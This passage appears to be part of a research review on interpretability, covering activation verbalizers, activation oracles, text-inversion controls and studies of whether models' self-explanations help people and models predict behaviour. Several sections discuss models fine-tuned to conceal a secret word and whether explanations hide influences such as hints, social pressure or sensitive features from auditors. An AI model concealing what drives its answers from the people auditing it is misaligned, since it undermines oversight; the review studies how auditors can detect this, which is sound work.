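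A reader could do well on this test by knowing the subject, without learning anything about the model. Every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option, while the model's original answer was usually right. On one of the two question sets, a reader that attributed the answer to the hint whenever the hint was wrong would score 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on questions where every hint was wrong, so that this shortcut wouldn't help.

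No reader gained more than 8% from either model's explanations. At the token just before the answer letter, none of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint.

A linear probe on the same activations did much better. Its scores on the two question sets were 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen questions where both the hint and the original answer were wrong, the probe reached 0.84 on the first set. So the activations contained information about the hint's effect that the explanations left out.

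The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples of this exact question, and Denamganaï chose the best-performing of nine tokens on Qwen. The probe may also have detected something related to the hint's effect, such as a conflict between the hint and the model's own preference, rather than the effect itself.

The verbalizer could describe hints at other token positions. At the last token of the hint, Qwen's explanations echoed the hint's content whether or not it went on to change the answer. An auditor could learn from these explanations that the model had processed the hint, but not whether it affected the answer.

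In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood found a similar gap using social pressure. A Qwen and a Gemma model answered survey questions with and without pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular option, and released autoencoders explained the models' activations. A classifier that used only the words in these explanations identified the model's answer almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98. It scored 0.81 and 0.92 on identifying the option the pressure favoured, in the cases Sood could measure, but only 0.58 to 0.60 on whether the pressure had changed the answer.

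When Qwen's prompt claimed that most people had chosen an option, the model's answer alone predicted the effect as well as the whole explanation did. Both scored 0.58, while a linear probe on the activations scored 0.86. When the prompt contained a person's stated opinion, the gap between the probe and the explanation was much smaller, with scores of 0.68 and 0.60.

Sood then tested whether reporting the effect would have helped reconstruction. Sood took 200 explanations per autoencoder and added to each a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had swayed the model, a false sentence on the same point, or an unrelated sentence. Reconstructions were no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and both were worse than with the unrelated sentence.

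Sood infers that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this fact. That is plausible, but the reconstructor may not have been trained on such sentences, and it could have learned to use them if the verbalizer had started writing them. So Sood's stronger conclusion does not follow, that no prompt or verbalizer should be able to recover the fact under this objective. The explanations in this test came from a different set of questions, on which the word classifier had predicted the effect quite well, with scores of 0.83 to 0.92. Sood considers that set an easier test because it has only 32 distinct claims, but something in the wording of those explanations did track the effect.

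Sood and Denamganaï reached different conclusions about how far to trust a language model as the reader. Sood planted an unusual word in every explanation from a run where pressure had changed the answer, then asked a judge to pick that explanation from a pair. The judge was right 43.0% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, so Sood used classifiers instead. Denamganaï's judge scored 0.976 on a similar check, but he told it that the planted word was central and put the same word in the true account. Sood's judge had no obvious reason to connect a strange word with social pressure, so its errors don't show that it would miss a plain statement. Neither study tested whether people would do better.

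### Finding a word that the model conceals

Denamganaï's theory allows activations to reveal more than the transcript when they carry information about the model's weights, such as a habit learned in fine-tuning. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, and explained the fine-tuned models' activations with autoencoders made for the original models.

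The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Torrielli and colleagues also separately analyzed the positions where models with different secret words had received identical text. At those positions, the explanations named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's no more than 2.8% of the time. The prompts contained none of the three words, so the difference must have come from the activations.

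The verbalizer also could not have learned a particular model's secret in training, because it never trained on the fine-tuned models. The result is therefore cleaner than Anthropic's audit of a planted motive, where the verbalizer did have such knowledge from training.

A secret word is also easier to uncover than the effect of a hint, because the verbalizer only has to name something the model is representing, whereas the effect of a hint depends on what the model would have answered without it. An auditor who did not know the secret would have to notice the word among many other claims, but a word that appears at one in every four to seven positions would be a strong lead.

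## Descriptions that come from the reader's own knowledge

Most tests of activation descriptions are easier to pass than naming a word that a model conceals. Suppose one model reads a sentence about Japan, and a second model receives the first model's activation and has to name the country's currency. If it answers "the yen", it may have found the yen in the activation, or it may have recovered only the word "Japan" and supplied the currency from memory. Researchers call it text inversion when the second model works out what the first one read and then answers from that text. Sometimes the question reveals enough that the second model can answer without the activation.

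All three routes lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the second model reported anything particular to the first.

### A baseline that sees only the input

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls the target model M₁ and the verbalizer M₂. The two can be copies of one model. Information about M₁ is privileged if someone could get it only by inspecting M₁'s internal states, not by prompting it.

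They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained model and prompts it for an answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The test questions covered six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the baseline, the researchers gave M₂ the original text and the question, but no activation. The table shows the share of correct answers when M₁ and M₂ were the same model:

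| Method | What M₂ receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One token's activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | Every token's activation | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. Success on these questions shows at most that the input is still recoverable from the activations, not that M₁ added anything to it.

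The baseline was given the text, though, while the verbalizers had only activations. To test whether text could be recovered from activations (text inversion), Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct it. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, Llama's average score was also 0.64. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain LIT's score, although this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

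### Teaching the target facts that the verbalizer lacks

M₂ can't answer from memory if the answer appears only in M₁'s training data. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food and a favourite board game, and fine-tuned M₁, but not M₂, on biographies and interviews about them.

The test, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes associated with each name, so M₂ can guess them. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third uses made-up names and attributes. LIT on Llama named the favourite board game 42% of the time in the first version and 1% in the second. For music, the figures were 33% and 6%. Both methods scored zero on every attribute in the third version.

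The shuffled version also shows that M₂ based its wrong answers on the name rather than on what M₁ had learned. When M₂ read activations from a model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts more often than the shuffled ones.

The activations themselves might have lacked the facts. To check, the researchers ran a larger version of the experiment with up to ten possible answers per attribute. A linear probe on the activations was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the activations contained some of the information. But the probe only had to choose from a fixed list, whereas the verbalizer had to produce an invented word in free text.

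They also taught M₂ the invented facts before training it to read activations, and it still scored zero. This is odd if missing knowledge was the only problem, because a verbalizer that knew the facts and could recover a name should have been right at least occasionally. The zeros are good evidence that the verbalizer failed, but weaker evidence about why it failed.

### Activation Oracles and hidden facts

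*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) responds to this challenge with a verbalizer trained on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after an activation.

They built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to state an attribute of that persona. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, before anyone trained those models on the personas, so they couldn't have learned the answers in training.

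So the oracle does recover some information specific to the target, though on open models it was wrong about six times in seven. The attributes were also ordinary words such as "pizza", in unfamiliar combinations. The oracle had to identify which familiar concept belonged to a person, which is easier than naming a food that exists only in the target's training data.

On models with a secret word, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle can also go wrong by reasoning further than the target did. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several clues that a user is Irish but hasn't drawn that conclusion. An oracle might draw it and report it as the target's belief. It would then have read the activation correctly but misreported what the target had concluded.

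### Same words, different states

About 600,000 of the oracle's training examples involve recovering nearby words, so it is well trained in text inversion. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) therefore looked for cases where the nearby words couldn't help. They gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary number. They then picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both.

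The words in each pair were identical, but the model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It may not have used the activations, or the activations of such bland phrases may contain little about the missing number.

Another of their tests concerned topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so its weights already contained information about these topics. Its answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. An auditor who saw only the normal output could easily have thought that information from the oracle's weights came from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of this work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard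 check, and also using tasks that text inversion can't solve.

The oracle did pass one such task. When the researchers steered the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the target's text hardly changed. A language model reading the text did not detect the steering, but the oracle detected it from the activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to eliminate text inversion through training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Switching to these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.44. The new oracles still frequently invent details.

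They also found that some poor results came from the scoring. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so one oracle had only chance accuracy (50%) on a test for flattery. But the probability it gave to "Yes" separated the two kinds of case well, scoring 0.83 where chance is 0.5. Jakkli and colleagues had already used this kind of score on their own flattery test and got only 0.60, so scoring by probability doesn't remove all of their negative results.

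The secret-word experiment that Torrielli and colleagues published in September 2026 is the cleanest control so far for both text inversion and the verbalizer's own knowledge, because models with different secrets processed identical text and shared a verbalizer. The descriptions still depended partly on that knowledge, since the verbalizer had already learned what "moon" means. The experiment shows that a verbalizer can identify a model's secret when the secret is a familiar concept, but it doesn't show what would happen with a concept the verbalizer had never learned.

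Few studies have such a control. Denamganaï acknowledges that the verbalizers in his line-up tests share a base model, and therefore priors, with the models they describe, and that his results don't separate the two.

### Why a model may read itself better

So far a shared model looks like a source of error, but it can also be an honest advantage. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (the first author is a different Li), trained several models to describe the sparse-autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction in place of a word and learned to write its Neuronpedia label. A language model then compared labels for new features with the stored ones. The researchers also tried the explainers on whole activations, which they hadn't trained on, and scored those descriptions by simulation, as OpenAI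 did with neurons. Both scores are out of 100:

| Explainer | Agreement with labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The 70B model is far more capable, yet it did worst when it started from a random projection, a linear map needed because the larger model uses longer vectors. In the last row, the researchers first fitted this map so that the small model's activations were close to the large model's for the same text. That closed over 80% of the gap on labels and more than half of it on whole activations, so much of the large model's disadvantage came from the format of the activations. Llama 3 8B, a close relative with different weights, did as well as the target, which also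 suggests that having similar representations matters more than being the same model.

Matching representations can't fully explain a model's advantage in explaining itself. In another task, the explainer saw a question with a hint and predicted whether Qwen3 8B would change its answer if the hint were removed, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama. The explainer saw only text, so the copy probably did better because it would have answered much as the target did. Using shared knowledge was legitimate here, since the question was about that knowledge. But models don't always have this advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites work in which models judged their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they judged other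 models'.

With enough training, one model can read another's activations at least almost as well as the other model reads its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one model to read activations from several families through adapters, small trained networks that convert each family's vectors into inputs the reader can use. When Qwen3-4B read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, its answers overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as Llama's own did (0.274 against 0.286). *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion the explicit goal. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction, so a person can check what each answer was based on. On Llama's activations, Llama initially scored 0.458 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.389. After four rounds of training on preferred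 reconstructions, Qwen3-4B was slightly ahead, at 0.624 to 0.608.

That last result may be biased in Qwen's favor, because a larger Qwen model answered the questions, graded the answers and supplied the training rewards. Still, the early gap clearly didn't come from a permanent barrier between model families.

Even a simple linear map can carry meaning across. In an informal experiment posted online in 2026, a researcher took 45 sparse-autoencoder features from Qwen2.5-7B and had the released verbalizer for that model explain them. The researcher then fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations to those of Gemma 3 27B, using 1,000 sentences, and had Gemma's verbalizer explain the mapped features. The measure of success was

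lift = similarity to Qwen's explanation of the same feature − average similarity to its explanations of the other features

Unrelated explanations would give a lift of about 0. The average lift was 0.16, and it rose to 0.21 when the researcher mixed each mapped feature with a typical Gemma activation. A weather feature produced text about weather. But a food and recipes feature produced text about mushrooms, and it is hard to tell whether the mushrooms came from the map or from the Gemma verbalizer's guessing. The two verbalizers never trained together, so a code private to either one can't account for their agreement.

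Training a reader on the model it will audit can make it worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that conceal a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on models hiding the same word found it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 94% for one trained on the original model. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the information was present but missing from its answers. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present throughout training and never helped to answer a question. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret.

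### Separating a private code from a lost prior or a mismatch

These results make it harder to interpret tests that swap in a foreign decoder to read a pair's explanations. A drop in score could mean that the original pair used a private code, that the new decoder lacks knowledge the old one used to fill gaps, or that the new decoder is bad at producing the target's kind of vector. Any of these could have caused the losses when researchers swapped reconstructors between model families.

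A fresh copy of the same base model, trained as a decoder on text that the pair did not write, is the most useful control. It has the target's knowledge and fits its activations, but it has had no chance to learn the code. Further decoders can then remove the other advantages:

| Decoder | Could know the code | Shares the target's knowledge | Fits the target's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
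| A fresh copy of the base model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fresh copy taught different facts | No | In part | Nearly |
| Another family, with a fitted map | No | In part | Roughly |

A drop from the first row to the second suggests a private code, provided the fresh copy does as well as the partner on ordinary descriptions that neither has seen. Flipping individual claims can then show whether the lost score depended on false wording. A further drop in the third row suggests the shared prior, at least for the facts that the researchers changed, as in PersonaQA. The remaining drop in the fourth row comes mostly from incompatibility, and partly from any other knowledge the two families don't share. If a better map or more training closes that gap, the explanation's wording did not cause it.

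The second and third rows require the target's weights, so outside auditors of a closed model can run only something like the fourth, where the three causes are hardest to tell apart.

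## Do explanations help people and other models predict behaviour?

Auditors without access to a closed model's weights can still observe its answers. They can test an explanation by asking someone to predict the model's next answer with and without it. The decoder in this test, which can be a person, predicts behaviour instead of reconstructing an activation.

A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The usual measure of an explanation's contribution is

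simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a model accepts or rejects loan applications. A predictor correctly predicts 70 of 100 decisions without explanations and 79 with them, a gain of 9 percentage points. The largest possible gain is 30 points, so dividing by it, as Denamganaï did for his line-ups, gives a normalized gain of 9/30, or 30%.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

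The subtraction still gives full credit to an explanation that only restates the answer, such as "I rejected the application". Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to control for it.

They trained T5, a Google language model, to predict the answers that other models gave to common-sense questions and to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. T5 made each prediction three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it was right from the explanation alone, the explanation counted as leaking. The researchers then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

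leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with the others)

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

| | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | +18 points |

The unadjusted gain is 18 points. The adjusted score is (25 − 10)/2, or 7.5 points, because the explanations that didn't give away the answer made predictions worse.

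The adjustment made a large difference. One model wrote its explanations without reference to its own answer. When given these explanations, T5 predicted 93.7% of the model's answers on the sentence task. The explanations' adjusted score was nevertheless −15.8 points, because the non-leaking ones misled T5. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 points on the same task.

Leakage isn't necessarily a fault, since people naturally mention the conclusion they are explaining. Estimated using T5, about 85% of the human explanations leaked on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task. But leakage this common exposes a weakness in the score, because the 3% of explanations that don't leak on the sentence task determine half of the result.

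Hase and colleagues also trained an explainer and a predictor together. They rewarded explanations that helped the predictor when it had the question, and penalized explanations that gave away the answer without the question. In one setting leakage fell from 86% to 75%, but with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four adjusted scores improved significantly. They warn that such joint training may widen the gap between what models and people get from a text, which is also a risk for natural language autoencoders.

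### Students, crowdworkers and volunteers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study tested five explanation methods, none of which produced prose. LIME lists the words or features that pushed the model towards its answer, with a weight for each. Three others gave a rule, a similar example, or a series of small edits that would change the answer. The fifth combined all four.

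In one test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's answers to new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by working out the correct answers themselves. In the other test, students saw an input and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the input.

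Accuracy was clearly higher than with no explanation in only two comparisons. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Showing a similar example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. The other estimates ranged from −2.6 to 7.4 points. Both improvements are tentative because the study made twenty overlapping comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation helped.

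In one case that shows what the explanations lacked, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The rule-based method's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive answer. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words, and the model rated it negative. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not help students predict the model's answer to the altered review.

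Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reason for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest link remains possible.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023; a different Chen from those mentioned earlier) turned to explanations that language models write about their own answers. They too asked about altered questions, which largely avoids leakage, because an explanation that gives away the old answer doesn't settle the new one. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly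 is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

The researchers had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge each altered question and decide what answer, if any, the explanation implied. When it implied one, the model gave that answer about 80% of the time. The researchers ran no test without explanations, so we can't tell from this figure how much the explanations helped. But a control showed that their content mattered. When the researchers made models argue for an answer they had not chosen, the match rate fell from 83% to 38%.

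People separately rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. Among explanations of the same question, these ratings had almost no correlation with the share of correct predictions (0.01 to 0.02). The raters' scores correlated much more strongly with one another (about 0.38), so noise in the ratings can't account for the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make them more predictive.

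The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested GPT-4 on the same kind of yes-or-no question, but added a baseline the earlier study lacked. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be noise. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

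The gain depended on how the researchers altered the question. After people saw the explanation, their accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with added background facts but fell by 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. People did worst when the new question reversed an assumption of the old one. Their accuracy on these questions was 36% before the explanation and 40% after, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

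The volunteers also explained their predictions. An explanation helped when it gave a criterion that applied to the new question. One volunteer read that a national programme provides free or reduced-price lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict an answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

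The participants in these three studies read explanations of answers, so the results don't show how well people could predict a model from a description of its activations. Such a description may be about something that never affects the answer.

### Five models predict eighteen others

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a more favourable result on a much larger scale, using models as predictors. It tested self-explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The five predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

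The questions came from seven datasets. Six contained yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh consisted of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. For the first six, the researchers took each altered question from another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This avoided the medically absurd combinations that an automatic editing method had produced. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

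A predictor saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the second answer with and without the model's explanation of the first. Explanations helped for all 18 models. These are some of the averages across the five predictors:

| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11% |
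| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 points | 28% |

The smallest models had the least predictive explanations, but beyond a modest size, explanations did not become more predictive as models grew. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest normalized gain. More reasoning before answering also made little difference to how predictive the explanations were. For the Qwen models, the short explanation in the answer was more predictive than the full written reasoning, which was about five times as long.

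The averages don't show how much the normalized gain varied by subject. It was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30%.

Some of the error is unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach an estimated normalized gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

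### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened about 15% of the time for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of the time for the larger models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would go straight again.

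If each predictor were wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in only 0.03% of cases. Their errors are clearly correlated. The explanation may have misled them all, they may share a wrong expectation, or the model may have given an unusual answer. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so 6% to 9% is best read as an upper limit on how often explanations did this kind of harm.

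The researchers checked whether models were hiding their use of sensitive characteristics. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This looks more like ordinary difficulty in describing how several factors combine than like concealment. However, the models had no obvious reason to conceal anything in these tasks, and the researchers leave open how well explanations would work when a model has such a reason.

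### Explanations by a different model

A predictor might benefit from any sensible argument for the model's answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family where there were three, and excluded predictors related to the writer of the explanation. The table shows normalized gains:

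| Family explained | Its own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In every family, predictors did better with the model's own explanations than with another model's, and the differences were statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude also cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The employee in the second record had been at the company longer and had more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read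 the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The table also shows that models that knew nothing about the target except its answer produced 88% to 95% of the gain. This suggests that most of what helped the predictors was a reasonable argument for the answer, which any capable model could supply. The part of the gain specific to the target is real but small, between 2 and 4 points.

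Much of the general benefit may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that don't happen. When an answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. All five predictors showed this tendency to some degree. The researchers count the correction as a benefit of explanations, but a predictor without the tendency would have less to gain. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started from higher accuracy and gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their normalized gains were also lower, at roughly 23% compared with about 34%. Today's stronger models might gain even less.

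A predictor from the same family as the target might have an advantage because they share a prior, since a trained copy of Qwen3 8B had predicted that model's answers much better than Llama did. The researchers checked for this advantage only by inspecting their results, and found no consistent pattern. Gemma 3 27B seemed to do relatively well with Gemma explanations, but OpenAI's predictors showed no advantage with GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash did relatively poorly with Gemini 3. Models in the same family can differ a lot in size and training, so these results are only weak evidence about exact copies.

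### The self-consistency objection

Researchers often call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't measure this.

One such test inserts a few words into a question. If the model's answer changes and its explanation doesn't mention the new words, the explanation fails. Another test suggests an answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the suggestion's influence. A third puts a mistake into the model's written reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes. All three tests compare the model's outputs with one another without examining the computation that produced them.

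Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use one process to choose its answers and another to write explanations that fit them. When they ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely for the same models and data, which suggests that the tests don't all measure faithfulness. They also built their own measure, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and they describe it as a measure of self-consistency too.

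Having another reader predict the model's behaviour from its explanation is a stricter test than checking that the two are consistent. "I considered all the patient's features" could easily pass a consistency check because it doesn't contradict anything the model might do next, but it doesn't help a reader predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues don't answer the objection directly, but their comparison with other models' explanations comes closest, since it subtracts what a plausible argument contributes to prediction by itself.

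Even this stricter test compares only inputs and outputs. Suppose one lending model decides by income and another by postcode, and in the available records income and postcode always favour the same decision. The explanation "income decided it" would help a reader predict both models equally well, though it is false for the postcode model. The models would differ only on applicants whose income and postcode favour different decisions, such as someone with a high income and an unfavourable postcode. Taking altered cases from real records keeps them realistic, but such applicants will be rare if the two features are strongly correlated. An auditor with access to the weights could instead change the model's internal representation of income and see whether its decision changes.

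### One model's reasoning in another model's hands

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave one model's written reasoning to other models and measured how often they reached the same answer. The other models were answering the question themselves, not trying to predict the first model, so the test shows how strongly the written reasoning influences their answers.

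The study tested five open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes. Before the models were given shared reasoning, another model removed any explicit statement of the answer from it so that they couldn't copy it. The models agreed with one another on 25% of the calculations at baseline and on up to 66% when they shared the same reasoning. On a second task, inferring an instruction from five examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

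The shared reasoning often led the models to the same mistake. Average accuracy on the calculations was at most about 40% with any of the shared texts, so where two models agreed 66% of the time, they must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least a quarter of all comparisons. Bad reasoning also made good models less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning and 24% with the smallest model's.

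The researchers then trained two small models further on medical calculations. After this training, other models given reasoning from one of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, agreed 39% of the time, up from 11%, but they were no more accurate (29%, compared with 30% before).

Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated some of the reasoning for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they had understood it. Reasoning that produced more agreement among models also got higher ratings, and agreement tracked the ratings better than accuracy did. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers only four ways of producing the reasoning. The raters also didn't use the reasoning to solve anything, since many lacked the medical knowledge. Hase and Bansal, and Chen and colleagues, found that texts people rate highly don't necessarily help them predict anything.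 Pal and colleagues warn that agreement between models may not carry over to people if the models share a bias.

### Why people and models predict differently

Hase and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and models as predictors. Three of the researchers took T5's place for 600 examples. In 78% of cases they agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked, but they agreed much less about whether it helped. In 159 examples, the explanation had turned a wrong prediction by T5 into a right one. It did the same for the human in only 50 of these, and in most of the others it made no difference to whether the human was right.

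People predicted human answers better than T5 did, while T5 was better at predicting models' answers. The average difference was about 13 points. T5 had been trained on the models' answers and the people had not, so training may explain part of its advantage.

Differences in background knowledge probably explain some of the rest. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer with "Omnivores can use chopsticks". A person who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, it will answer no, without contradicting its explanation. Another model trained on similar text may have learned the same error and so predict the answer correctly.

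The instructions matter as well, because agreeing on what a text implies seems to be easier than agreeing on what its author will do. When Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. When Hong and Roth asked what GPT-4 would answer next, their model judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

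In that study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 31 points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for the volunteers. The judges' results also include explanations from two other models. The judges could decline to predict, whereas the volunteers had to guess every time, so some of the judges' gain may come from declining less often once they had an explanation. Another difference is that people in some tests had to rely on memory. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

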